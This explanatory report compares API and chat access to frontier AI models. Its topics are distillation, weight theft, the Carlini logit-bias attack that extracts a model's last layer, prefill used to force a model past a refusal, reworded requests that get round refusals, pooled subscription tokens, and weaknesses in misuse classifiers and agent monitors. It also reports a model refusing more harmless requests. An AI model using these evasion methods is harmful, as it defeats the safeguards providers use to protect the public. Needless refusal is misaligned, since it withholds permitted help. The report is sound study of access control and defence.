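# Whether API or chat access better controls the spread of frontier AI models, and the effect on open-weight alternatives

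## Ways of giving access to a model, and what is meant by its spread

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model at or near the limit of what AI can do at the time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train such models, keep the best ones on their own machines, and sell access to them in two main forms. A chat interface is the provider's own app or website, where people converse with the model. An application programming interface (API) lets a customer's software send requests to the model on the provider's servers and receive its outputs. Other developers, including Meta and DeepSeek, have published models that anyone can download. Providers and governments worry that capabilities that are dangerous, or merely expensive to develop, will spread from the restricted models to people the provider never meant to have them. People argue over the form of access because a provider can still change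 it after training has ended.

The main thing a developer keeps or gives away is a file of weights, the numbers that a model acquires in training. *How Does Access Impact Risk?* (Brammer, 2023), a study for the US think tank the Institute for Security and Technology, defines weights as the values that specify how the model turns an input into an output. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI announced in 2020, has 175 billion of them. *Background for understanding the diffusion of large language models* (Cottier, 2022) calculates that they fill about 350 gigabytes at two bytes each. A file of that size fits on an ordinary disk, and anyone with a copy can run and alter the model without the developer's knowledge. Inference means running a trained model on an input. Somebody's computers must hold the weights during inference, and the ways of giving access differ first of all in whose computers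 those are.

### One request by four routes

A programmer who uses a chat interface to find a bug in a 200-line program chooses little beyond the wording of the question. The programmer logs in, pastes the code into a box and types the question. The provider's software adds the earlier turns of the conversation and its own instructions, which the programmer usually does not see, and may check all of this text for forbidden content. The model then runs on the provider's servers, and the provider can also check the answer before the page displays it.

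Through the API, the programmer's own software sends the code together with a secret key that identifies the account. The customer writes the standing instructions that the chat product would have supplied, chooses settings such as the maximum length of the answer, and receives text that can go straight into another program without anyone reading it. The software can immediately send thousands more requests, up to the provider's limit. If the customer is a company with its own users, the provider knows the company but may know nothing about the person who made the request. Some providers also let API customers fine-tune a model (train it further on examples they supply) while the weights stay on the provider's servers.

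A coding agent, such as OpenAI's Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code, is a program that works on a user's files by calling a model repeatedly. It sends the user's request and the relevant files to the provider's servers, the model replies with an action, such as running the tests, and the agent carries out the action on the user's machine and sends back the result. The cycle continues until the task is done or the agent stops without finishing it, so one request may take dozens of calls to the model. The agent is a first-party product, like the chat interface, because the provider wrote it, but its traffic is long, automatic and full of code, and looks much more like an API customer's.

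A programmer who downloads a model's weights can run it on suitable hardware without going through the developer, who therefore cannot log requests, refuse them or learn that anyone made them. The main obstacle is hardware. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) calculated in *Beyond Release* that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B needs at least 11 of Nvidia's H100 chips at its original precision and 12 to handle its longest inputs, which would cost about $300,000 before servers. A small version of DeepSeek-R1, with 8 billion parameters, could run on a personal computer. People who cannot afford the chips for a large downloadable model can pay a hosting company to run it and give them access through the company's own API. The host can monitor its customers and cut them off, but those customers can go to another host.

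People often call these downloadable models open source. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* instead uses "open-weight" for most of them, because their developers publish the weights without the training code or data.

### Structured access and the gradient of release

Much of the vocabulary for these arrangements comes from two works published a year apart. One of them, *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022), described a way of deploying AI that lets people use a system without ever receiving a copy. The paper treats a model as both information that people can inspect, copy and pass on, and a tool that can write an essay or sort social media posts. A developer who runs the model on its own servers can let people use the tool without giving them the file.

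Shevlane's case for doing so starts with the weakness of the alternative, publishing some parts of a project and withholding others. Researchers at Microsoft worried that their chatbot DialoGPT produced offensive text, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to generate text. Users couldn't use the model without that code, but those who found a substitute online could use it for anything. No partial release would have allowed only the harmless uses. A developer also can't take back what it has published or stop recipients from passing it on. Shevlane's shorter essay, *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, connects this with the Collingridge dilemma, the theory that by the time a technology's effects are clear, it is too late to reverse them. A developer that has kept the weights can still withdraw the model or restrict what it does.

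Structured access needs two kinds of control. Controls on use govern who may use the system and for what. A developer can build them into the model, by not training it to do certain things, or into the procedures around it, by vetting customers, capping their requests and closing accounts. Controls on modification and reproduction stop users from escaping those rules by altering the model or making a similar one, as a spammer might do to get around a ban on spam.

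Shevlane's main example was GPT-3, which approved users could reach through a web interface and an API. OpenAI sorted uses into those it considered generally safe, such as extracting keywords from a passage, those it forbade, such as spam, and those it judged case by case. It also wanted to stop customers from building an open-ended chatbot on the model, though one that answered only mathematics questions would probably have been allowed. In late 2022 OpenAI launched its own open-ended chatbot, ChatGPT. OpenAI's early rules for GPT-3 show how, with an API, the customer designs the product and so takes on part of the responsibility for safety.

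*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access to AI systems, rather than just open and closed, based on systems that developers made public between 2018 and 2022.

| Level | Example | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | DeepMind's Gopher, Google's Imagen | Decide what outsiders learn about the system |
| Gradual or staged | OpenAI's GPT-2 | Study harms between one stage and the next |
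| Hosted | Midjourney, ChatGPT | Confine users to simple inputs and outputs; revoke access |
| Cloud-based or API | GPT-3 | Track users, limit their rate of requests, add functions such as fine-tuning |
| Downloadable | Meta's OPT-175B | Withhold the training data and other components; tracking misuse is difficult |
| Fully open | GPT-J, BLOOM | Very little, since every component is public |

In this scheme, a developer can open a hosted, API or downloadable model to everyone or only to selected users. Solaiman ranks API access one step more open than hosted access because it lets outsiders study a model better. EleutherAI, a research collective, used its evaluation software on OpenAI's API to work out the undisclosed sizes of GPT-3 models. But Solaiman also says the API gives providers good ways to track and limit users. A more open position on the gradient therefore gives outsiders more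 insight, but does not necessarily reduce the provider's power to stop misuse.

Neither work was designed to settle a choice between API and chat. The dispute in those years was over whether to publish weights, and both interfaces keep them unpublished. Brammer's seven-level scale, which builds on this earlier work, has no separate level for chat products. Its only level between published papers and deeper research access is "query API access". The earlier terms are still in use. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) sets out both the gradient and structured access before proposing its own tiers, which regulators would administer instead of developers.

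If the developer decides who may do what with a model, structured access concentrates power in companies with a commercial interest in the decision. Solaiman lists avoiding such concentration among the most prominent arguments for giving access to systems. Shevlane replies that governments or independent bodies could set the rules, and that publishing a model gives each user the freedom to use it but no say over how others use it. Wider access also need not favour the weak. When handcuffs become widely available, the police gain from them because they have the legal authority to use them. This reply shows that publishing weights is a poor substitute for collective control, but it is weaker as a defence of current practice, in which the provider mostly sets its own terms of access.

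### Four meanings of spread

"Spread" can refer to at least four things, and an interface that hinders one may do nothing about another. Cottier's 2022 report for Rethink Priorities, *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, uses the narrower term "diffusion" for the transfer of artifacts between actors, including trained models, code, datasets and algorithmic insights. This definition excludes harmful use by customers. A fraudster who uses a chatbot to write convincing letters does not acquire the model, and loses the ability when the provider closes the account. The capability has still reached someone the provider would have refused, and this is the harm that use controls address.

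More people can misuse a model through chat than through an API, because a good chat interface requires no technical skill. Solaiman and colleagues point out that this ease of use helps malicious people as well as everyone else, and that some have consulted popular chat interfaces in connection with terrorist attacks, while others used early versions of ChatGPT and Google's Bard to produce malicious code. An API takes more skill to use, but each user can do more with it by automating requests. The provider can authenticate API customers, limit their rate of requests and block them, although someone with a stolen key can pass for a legitimate customer. Whether chat's wider access or the API's automation matters more depends on the type of harm.

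A customer who copies a model's capabilities from its outputs keeps them even after losing access to the model. In a method known as distillation, a rival collects a model's answers in bulk and trains its own model on them. In September 2026 three US agencies, the NSA, the FBI and CISA, said that six AI firms based in China had done this on a large scale to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). The interface determines how many outputs a customer can gather, how cheaply, and in how much detail, but it cannot prevent distillation altogether, because a person or a program can save any text that appears on a screen.

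In independent replication, another developer builds a comparable model with its own data and computers. Cottier defines the term strictly: the developer must train a model from scratch with the same architecture and come within 2% of the original's performance on the same benchmarks. Meta's OPT-175B met that standard 23 months after OpenAI published GPT-3. DeepMind had needed only seven months to produce Gopher, a better model with a somewhat different design. Cottier found that the cost of computing power slowed developers most, followed by scarce expertise, and that publicity about GPT-3's abilities sped them up most. DeepMind and Google's AI laboratories already had the engineers, data and chips, but they had not known that such models were so useful. An interface affects replication mainly through this kind of publicity. A successful launch of either an API or a chat product generates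 it, though a chat product open to the public probably generates more than an API open to approved developers.

Someone who steals a model's weights gets the whole model at once. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) puts the cost of training a frontier model at hundreds of millions of dollars and counts protecting weights against the most capable adversaries among the hardest problems in AI security. The choice between API and chat access does little to prevent theft, because both leave the weights on the same servers, where their safety depends on the developer's security. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that Article 55(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk to protect them from unauthorised access, release and theft. The accompanying code of practice calls for encryption, safeguards against insiders and simulated attacks. It also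 calls for hardened interfaces, which a chat product needs as much as an API does. The type of access still has some bearing on theft, since Solaiman and colleagues list the stealing of information about a model among the risks of an API.

Leaks are more common when weights have already been shared outside the developer. Brammer reports that Meta's LLaMA appeared online in 2023, a week after the company began taking requests for it from researchers. According to Solaiman, the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion leaked 12 days after its developer opened a hosted version.

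### The choice a provider faces

The interface therefore directly affects only two kinds of spread, harmful use and copying from outputs. But few providers offer only an API or only chat. By early 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their leading models through both. In practice, providers decide which interface to open first, to whom, and with which features. OpenAI has done this in both orders, offering GPT-3 to approved users through the API years before ChatGPT existed, and opening its image generator DALL·E 2 as a hosted product seven months before adding an API.

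The labels "API" and "chat" can also mislead. A chat product that shows a model's full reasoning may give a copyist more than an API that returns only short answers, and an API for a few hundred vetted companies may be easier to police than a free app with millions of users. It is more accurate to compare interfaces by the inputs a user controls, the processing the provider applies, and the outputs the user sees. For a given model, the question is whether withholding the API, or limiting some of its features to vetted customers, reduces harmful use and copying compared with opening all access at once, and for how long.

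Restricting access to a model more tightly may leave developers of open-weight models with fewer outputs to learn from. It may also bring them users, since customers can download a model instead if a provider refuses them or they dislike its supervision. Some demand for downloadable models exists whatever the provider does. OpenAI let customers use and fine-tune GPT-3 through its API, yet Rethink Priorities still found researchers who wanted the weights of a similar model and developers willing to publish them.

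## What an API lets a user do that a chat interface does not

*What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) calls the combination of inputs, processing and outputs an interface profile, and treats each part as a separate decision by the provider. APIs used to have a much wider profile than chat products. Since 2024, however, OpenAI and Anthropic have removed several of the features that made the difference, at least from their leading models, and software can now use some of their subscriptions in much the same way as an API. The main advantage API customers still have over chat users is higher volume, though they also control the standing instructions and can serve other people.

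| Feature | Chat interface | API |
|---|---|---|
| Automation | A person types each request | Software sends requests, up to a rate limit |
| Standing instructions | The provider writes them; users can add preferences | The customer writes them |
| Conversation history | The provider keeps it | The customer's software can usually send and edit it |
| Sampling settings | The provider chooses them | Once standard; now missing from several leading models |
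| Prefill | Not offered | DeepSeek offers it; Anthropic has withdrawn it from newer models |
| Logprobs | Not shown | Once common; not available on GPT-6 Astra |
| Fine-tuning | Not offered | Some models only; OpenAI is closing its service |
| End users | The account holder | Anyone the customer's product serves |

### Volume, instructions and other people's users

An API customer can buy answers in bulk. Anthropic charges half price for batches, in which a customer submits many requests together and collects the answers later. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, the model's batch price is $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, a token being a word or part of a word. At that rate, a million questions of 200 tokens, each with 1,000 tokens of reasoning and answer, would cost about $10,400. A person typing one question a minute into a chat window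 for eight hours a day would need more than five years to ask as many.

A retailer might spend that money on sorting a million complaints, a fraudster on writing a million personalised letters, and a rival developer on collecting a million answers to train its own model. Rate limits slow all three down, but providers want to sell this capacity. According to its *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), Anthropic raised its limits across the API in June 2026 and moved most organisations to a higher tier. A chat user can also automate the website, though this is usually slower than using the API.

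API customers can also write the model's standing instructions, often called the system prompt, though the importance of this control is harder to weigh. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, a reference page for developers, describes them as instructions the model should follow "regardless of messages sent by the user". A bank can use them to keep its assistant on the subject of banking. In a chat product, users can save their own preferences, but the provider's instructions stay in place. The programmer Willison (2026) writes in *A pelican for GPT-5.5 via the semi-official Codex backdoor API* that one reason to test new models through an API is that ChatGPT's hidden instructions might affect the results.

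Someone with bad intentions could use the system prompt to present a harmful request as routine work, for example by telling the model that it assists a team of security testers. Someone trying to copy the model could use the system prompt to get every answer in a format ready for training another model. Neither gains much, because a chat user can type most of the same text into the first message, though it carries less authority there, and the model's training and the provider's filters apply in both cases.

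API customers have also usually been able to edit earlier parts of a conversation, including the model's replies, because their software sent the whole conversation with every request. Developers do this for ordinary reasons, such as shortening a long conversation or adding a tool halfway through. People trying to copy Claude made such edits to get at its hidden reasoning, which Anthropic returns to API customers only in encrypted form. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that a user who edited the conversation before an encrypted block could get the model to decrypt and print the block.

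Anthropic's API now returns an error if a customer sends such a block back after changing what came before it. The rule covers every account on Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. On four slightly older models, it covers only accounts created since 31 August 2026. People who use Claude's own apps did not have to change anything, because those apps manage the history. Of the recent restrictions, this one most clearly addresses a weakness in the API that the chat product did not share.

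An API customer can also build the model into a product for its own users, and most business use of these models depends on this. One abusive person may then be hidden among a company's thousands of legitimate users, and a reseller can mix the traffic of many customers. Providers have begun asking for more detail about these users. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* asks developers whose applications serve individuals to send a stable, privacy-protecting identifier for each person. In October 2026 Anthropic introduced user profiles, which let a platform or reseller state which of its customers each request is for. Anthropic can then restrict or ban that customer rather than the whole organisation. Both measures rely on information from the intermediary, so they help most with companies that want to cooperate.

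### Sampling settings and prefill

A language model writes one token at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token. Sampling settings control how the software picks from these probabilities. A low temperature makes it choose the most likely token almost every time, and a high one gives unlikely tokens a better chance. Two other settings, top-p and top-k, exclude unlikely tokens. A developer extracting dates from contracts wants a low temperature, because the same contract should give the same dates, while someone generating ideas for names wants a higher one. Varied answers also help an attacker who repeats a request hoping the model will eventually comply, and someone copying the model who wants several solutions to the same problem.

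OpenAI's best models no longer accept temperature, top-p or logprobs. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must remove these settings from any request in which the model reasons before answering, and GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol always reason. Developers can avoid the restriction on three cheaper models in the family, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, by switching reasoning off.

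Anthropic restricted the same settings in steps. In 2025 it told developers moving to Claude Sonnet 4.5 to set temperature or top-p, but not both. Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, rejected any value but the default. The *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* now tells developers to omit the settings. Neither company's guide gives a security reason for this, and the effect on copying is probably small, because a customer can still send the same question many times and usually get different answers.

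Prefill is more closely connected with misuse. It lets a customer write the opening words of the model's reply, which the model then continues. In an example from Anthropic's 2025 documentation, the customer supplies "Hello, my name is" and the model continues with "Claude". Developers often used prefill to start a reply with a curly bracket, so that the model would produce data their software could read, without introductory remarks. An attacker can instead start the reply with words of agreement, so that a model that would normally refuse has to continue a reply that already accepts the request.

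Prefill can also help someone copy a model. Libon and colleagues found that a single prefilled word undid much of the effect of one proposed defence against distillation. They report that Anthropic removed prefill from Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 onwards, while DeepSeek's API still offers it. Claude Fable 5.2 returns an error if a request includes a prefill or forces the model to call a particular tool. Developers can still get data in a fixed format through a separate feature that enforces the format. This replaces the most common legitimate use of prefill without letting customers put words of agreement into the model's reply.

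### Logprobs and the theft of a last layer

Before choosing a token, the model computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities, and the logarithm of each probability is a logprob. OpenAI's API used to return the logprobs of the five most likely tokens on request. Developers used them to measure the model's confidence. For example, a program might delete an email that the model labels as spam with a probability of 0.98, but ask a person to check one labeled with a probability of 0.55. Someone training a copy of the model can learn more from logprobs than from text alone, because they show how the original model rated alternatives to each token it wrote.

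Ordinary API access also exposed part of the model itself. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used it to extract the last layer of two OpenAI models. That layer multiplies the hidden state h, a list of numbers that changes with the prompt, by a fixed table of weights W to produce the logits, z = W·h. The length of h, called the hidden dimension, indicates how wide the model is and is much smaller than the vocabulary. In the largest of Meta's first LLaMA models, it is 8,192, against a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens.

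In a tiny model with a vocabulary of five tokens and a hidden dimension of two, W has five rows and two columns, so every list of five logits is a combination of the same two columns. Two prompts will normally give two independent lists, and any third list will then be a combination of those two. A customer who notices this can conclude that the hidden dimension is two without seeing W or h.

For a real model, the attacker collects the logits for n prompts and makes them the columns of a matrix Q. Then Q = W·H, where the columns of H are the n hidden states. The rank of Q, the number of independent columns, cannot exceed the hidden dimension and normally equals it once there are enough prompts. Rounding errors make every column look slightly independent of the rest, so Carlini and colleagues calculated the singular values of Q, which measure how much of the matrix lies in each independent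 direction, and looked for a sudden drop. On Pythia 1.4B, an open model, the number of large singular values rose with each query to 2,048, the true hidden dimension, and then stopped rising.

The same calculation also gives the attacker the last layer's weight matrix W, but only as the product W·G, where G is an unknown square matrix whose sides equal the hidden dimension.

No commercial API the researchers knew of returned every logit, so they had to reconstruct them. OpenAI let customers add a bias to the logits of up to 300 tokens, to steer the model towards or away from particular words. The researchers used a large bias to push four tokens of their choice into the top five, alongside the token that would have ranked first anyway. Subtracting one of the five logprobs from another cancels the normalising term they share, and correcting for the known bias leaves the difference between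 the two original logits. Each query therefore revealed four logits relative to the top token's, and further queries with other tokens filled in the rest.

The team tested five models with OpenAI's permission:

| OpenAI model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding it | Cost of the whole last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
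| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five dimensions were correct and asked the researchers not to publish the last two, but such details did not stay secret for long. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) independently identified the same weakness and estimated gpt-3.5-turbo's dimension at about 4,096, at a cost of under $1,000. It also points out that outsiders could use the method to check whether a provider had changed a model or to identify which model produced an output.

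The attack copied only a small part of a model, its last layer. In the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA, that layer holds about 262 million weights, or 0.4% of the total. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to reach the layers beneath it, because the operations there are not linear, and they knew of no immediate practical use for the layer they had taken. They left open whether such attacks would ever threaten developers more than distillation already does. The result mattered because providers had assumed that an API kept every weight secret, and the attack recovered some of them using two minor API features.

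OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs in response to make the attack harder or more expensive. One remedy the researchers suggested was to forbid requests that combine a logit bias with logprobs, because the combination made the attack about ten times cheaper. Removing logprobs alone would not have stopped it, because an attacker could still work out the logits from the text by adjusting the biases until a different token came first, using roughly 15 times as many queries per logit.

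Logits can also reveal attributes that the user's query did not ask about. In *What do your logits know?* (2026), a simple classifier recovered such attributes at better than chance, even with only 100 data points and the model's top 20 logits. This affects privacy more than copying, but it gives providers another reason to return only text.

Logprobs have since become rare on the strongest models. In *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, developers noted that none of the company's reasoning models had offered them since o1-preview, and asked how else they could score confidence. In another thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, developers quoted an error message saying that reasoning models do not support logprobs, but they also got some from GPT-5.1. According to a reply to a developer using Gemini 2.0 Flash in the forum thread *OpenAI API compatibility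 and logprobs*, Google's OpenAI-compatible interface did not yet support them.

Libon and colleagues attribute the general retreat to the risk of extraction. That explanation fits the 2024 changes well but is less certain for the reasoning models, because OpenAI gives no reason in its guide to GPT-6 and removes the temperature setting, which looks harmless, under the same rule. In either case, the restrictions hinder copying only to a limited extent, since the usual way to distil a language model is to train on its text.

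### Fine-tuning

A hospital could fine-tune a model on its own style of discharge letter, and a software company could train one to sort support tickets into its own categories. Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safeguards. Fine-tuning access does little to help a customer copy the model, because the customer still sees only its outputs.

OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning platform in stages. On 7 May 2026 it stopped accepting organisations that had never used the platform, and on 2 July it shut out those that had not run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can train models until 6 January 2027 and use them until OpenAI retires the underlying base models. The service had already fallen behind, and a developer complained in the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* that it covered only GPT-4.1 variants and, for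 reinforcement learning, o4-mini. The software company Tessl wrote after the announcement that business customers could still fine-tune Gemini through Google's Vertex AI and Claude through Amazon Bedrock.

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can already set the temperature, write the start of the reply, read every logit and train the model further, and no provider can withdraw these features. A fraud-detection firm that relied on logprobs and a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 therefore has a technical reason to switch to an open-weight model, regardless of OpenAI's prices or rules, and an attacker has the same reason.

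### Subscriptions that work like an API

A subscriber logs in to Codex with a ChatGPT account. Codex stores a token that proves the login and sends it with each request to OpenAI's servers. Any other program that can read the token can send requests to the same address.

Willison showed how easy this is on 23 April 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in Codex and ChatGPT but briefly held back the API, saying that API deployments "require different safeguards". Codex's source code is public, so Willison had Claude Code, Anthropic's rival agent, study how Codex stores its authentication tokens and then build a plugin that uses them to send the model any prompt. The plugin worked from the command line, so a script could call it. Willison says it should also handle images, continuing conversations and tools. Willison could also set the model's reasoning effort. A request for a drawing of a pelican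 on a bicycle used 39 reasoning tokens by default and 9,322 at a higher setting.

Willison had already reached another model, GPT-5-Codex-Mini, in the same way in November 2025, before its API opened. GPT-5.5 was available through the API by 25 April (Willison, 2026, *GPT-5.5 prompting guide*).

The plugin let subscribers automate their use of GPT-5.5 before the API was released, but every request still went to OpenAI's servers under a paying subscriber's account, where the company could inspect it and apply the subscription's limits. The plugin did not restore the older API features, since Willison mentions neither logprobs nor fine-tuning. For two days, the missing API was therefore an obstacle mainly to businesses that wanted to build GPT-5.5 into products for their customers, and much less to programmers who wanted to run scripts.

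OpenAI had already accepted this kind of use. On 30 March, Romain Huet of OpenAI wrote that the company wanted people to use Codex and their ChatGPT subscription "wherever they like", including in the third-party coding tools OpenCode and Pi. Peter Steinberger, whom OpenAI had recently hired, later confirmed that the company officially supported this. Steinberger had created OpenClaw, an agent that ran on people's existing AI subscriptions. Anthropic had blocked OpenClaw from using Claude subscriptions, according to Willison, and OpenAI then announced that OpenClaw could use OpenAI subscriptions.

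The dispute was at least partly about money. Both companies sell subscriptions at a large discount to their API prices, so a third-party agent running on a subscription can cost the provider far more than a person typing questions. The same discount would benefit anyone collecting outputs to train another model. *The Codex Subscription API* (2026) describes tools that use Codex subscriptions as an API, from small plugins to proxies that pool several accounts, and attributes their growth to OpenAI's approval. Pooling lets users combine the usage limits of many subscriptions and makes it harder for the provider to tell how many people are using them.

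Anthropic now gives some subscribers an official way to run scripts. Since October 2026, its Max, Ultra and Team plans have included monthly API credits, which subscribers can spend under the API's standard prices and limits.

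## How providers detect and stop misuse on each interface

Suppose someone asks a frontier model for working attack code against a flaw in a hospital's remote-login software. To stop them on either interface, the provider can check who holds the account, train the model to refuse, run classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) on the request and reply, review the account's earlier requests, and suspend the account. The model is usually the same on both interfaces, so the comparison depends mostly on what the provider knows about the person asking. The provider knows more about individuals who use chat, while with the API it often knows more about the paying organisation but sometimes nothing about the person behind the request.

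OpenAI has treated misuse through chat and misuse through the API as separate problems. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026), when the company released that model through the API after a brief delay, it updated the system card, the safety document that accompanies a release, to describe the additional safeguards.

### Account checks

A chat account usually belongs to one person, and the provider may know little more about them than an email address, a phone number and a rough location, all of which they can disguise. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, describes three accounts whose users worked in or for Iranian state propaganda bodies. Anthropic blocks access from Iran, so they registered with foreign phone numbers and VPNs, which hide a user's location. They then told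 Claude their locations, employers and jobs. Anthropic traced the accounts to the institutions through these remarks, the official footers on their documents and public information about the people involved. What users write can reveal more about them than their registration details, provided the company can read it.

API customers have to pay, and business customers often have a contract and a name that the provider can look up. The provider can also ask for more information before giving access to its most dangerous models. OpenAI's developer page *Cybersecurity checks* tells customers of GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised security model, to list the network addresses from which they will send requests.

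Thieves search public code, mobile apps and websites for API keys that companies have exposed by accident. Anthropic points out that a stolen key gives them free computing and hides their identity. Subscriptions can be stolen too. One criminal operation distributed malware disguised as AI tools, including Claude Code, to collect both API keys and the session tokens that keep subscribers logged in. When the victim is a business, the provider at least knows whom to warn.

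### Refusals

If the account raises no suspicion, the model may still refuse, because the developer has trained it to reject some requests. This training applies to both chat and API access because it is part of the model's weights.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers the first model the company rates "Critical" for cybersecurity. With suitable tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI tested it on a fixed set of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around refusal training. Astra refused 91.5% of those about cybersecurity and 98.2% of those in the most severe biological category. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59.0% and 10.3% respectively. The comparison exaggerates the improvement because OpenAI had its attacker models write the prompts to defeat earlier models. If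 one cybersecurity prompt in twelve still works, someone with API access can try thousands automatically, although each failure gives the provider another suspicious request to notice.

Users also get around refusals by rewording their requests. A Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic asked Claude to name real individuals as militants so that the security forces would act against them. When Claude refused, the operator switched to attributing the claims to anonymous sources. When Claude identified a dossier for a Malaysian election operation as political defamation, the user negotiated milder wording and kept building the same system. The refusals alone did not stop either operation, and Anthropic eventually removed both accounts.

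OpenAI has also trained Astra to apply a stricter standard when told to, and OpenAI turns this on for accounts it considers higher risk. Under the stricter standard, Astra refuses most requests that could serve either attack or defence. What Astra refuses therefore depends partly on how risky OpenAI considers the account, and that risk is easier to judge for one chat user than for an API customer whose product serves thousands of people.

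### Classifiers on requests and replies

OpenAI checks conversations with Astra in two stages. A fast classifier first flags text about cybersecurity or biological or chemical hazards. The flagged text then goes to a slower "safety reasoner", a language model trained to classify the kind of risk a reply poses and block the worst replies.

For higher-risk uses, another set of classifiers monitors the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while generating text. If their pattern suggests that harmful text is coming, the system pauses output to the user until a separate check is complete.

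SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested Astra with safeguards in place. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, compared with 66.2% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. However, Astra allowed 95.3% of harmless requests, compared with 99% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which means it turned away nearly five times as many.

OpenAI tells developers that its cybersecurity safeguards on the API differ from those in Codex. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, the company may delay a streamed reply to a suspicious user of an API customer's product while it runs further checks. If the reply fails those checks, the user sees none of it.

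Some API customers have a zero data retention agreement, under which the provider does not store their requests or the model's replies. *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a third-party guide to the model, says that OpenAI normally keeps abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days and that customers need its approval for zero retention. A hospital or a bank may have good reasons to want such an agreement, but if the provider later suspects the customer of misuse, its investigators can't read the customer's earlier requests.

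OpenAI partly makes up for this by adding checks on each request from these customers. A suspicious request can produce an error, even in the middle of a reply. OpenAI can still restrict a customer whose suspicious activity passes a threshold, so it presumably keeps some count of flags without keeping the text.

An API can also make it harder to tell which requests belong together, because the provider doesn't always keep the conversation history. This problem affects a separate OpenAI monitor that looks for AI agents going beyond their users' instructions. For some API requests, the monitor can't connect an agent's steps or pause the agent automatically, and OpenAI doesn't apply it to Astra in an older interface, the Chat Completions API. OpenAI reports no such gap in its misuse monitor, which scans all conversations, but recognising an attack built up over many requests also requires connecting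 them.

### Why a single flag proves little

Harmful requests are a tiny share of all requests, so even an accurate classifier flags mostly innocent people. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations from a single week and found requests that broke the company's election integrity rules in about 0.002% of them, or 20 in a million.

A classifier might catch 95% of harmful exchanges and wrongly flag 0.1% of harmless ones. If ten of a provider's million exchanges were harmful, the classifier would flag nine or ten of those and about 1,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct. At ten minutes each, reviewing the flags would take about 170 hours. The provider might accept this error rate for blocking replies, since it would interrupt only one harmless exchange in a thousand, but it could not reasonably suspend accounts on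 the same evidence.

A second classifier reduces the problem. If it also catches 95% of harmful exchanges and clears 99% of the harmless ones that reach it, about nine harmful exchanges and ten harmless ones remain flagged. This assumes the two classifiers make unrelated mistakes, which is optimistic because a virologist's ordinary question may trigger both. OpenAI trains Astra's refusals in biology separately from its classifiers so that the same trick is less likely to defeat both.

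Counting flags by account helps even more. Suppose the million exchanges come from 10,000 accounts with 100 exchanges each, and the provider reviews only accounts with at least three flags. An innocent account has about a 1 in 7,000 chance of reaching three. If all ten harmful requests came from one account, that account will almost certainly reach three.

| What the provider reviews | Where the ten harmful requests come from | Innocent cases to review | Harmful cases found |
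|---|---|---|---|
| Every flagged exchange | Anywhere | About 1,000 exchanges | 9 or 10 exchanges |
| Accounts with three or more flags | One account | 1 or 2 accounts | The account, almost certainly |
| Accounts with three or more flags | Ten accounts, one request each | 1 or 2 accounts | Probably none |
| Accounts with any flag | Ten accounts, one request each | About 950 accounts | 9 or 10 accounts |

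Counting flags by account also makes up for a weaker classifier. Even if the attacker disguised the requests well enough that the classifier missed half of them, the single account would still reach three flags about 95% of the time. OpenAI reasons similarly about biological weapons. It worries less about one bad reply getting through because it expects an attacker would need repeated, tailored help over several steps.

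False flags are spread unevenly because security testers and virologists repeatedly trigger classifiers in their legitimate work. A real provider would therefore have more than one or two innocent accounts to review. Vetted access, which OpenAI offers in both fields, removes some of these accounts from review.

Splitting the work between accounts removes most of the benefit. With one harmful request in each of ten accounts, the provider has about a 4% chance of finding any of them at the three-flag threshold. If it lowers the threshold to one flag, it must again review hundreds of innocent people. It has to link the ten accounts instead, for example through shared payment details, network addresses or habits.

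Anthropic found one person in Bangladesh rotating through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake political news. The person's program requested 15 headlines, three detailed stories and 15 image prompts each time. Such regularity can help link accounts. Anthropic has since built detection based on the operation's behaviour.

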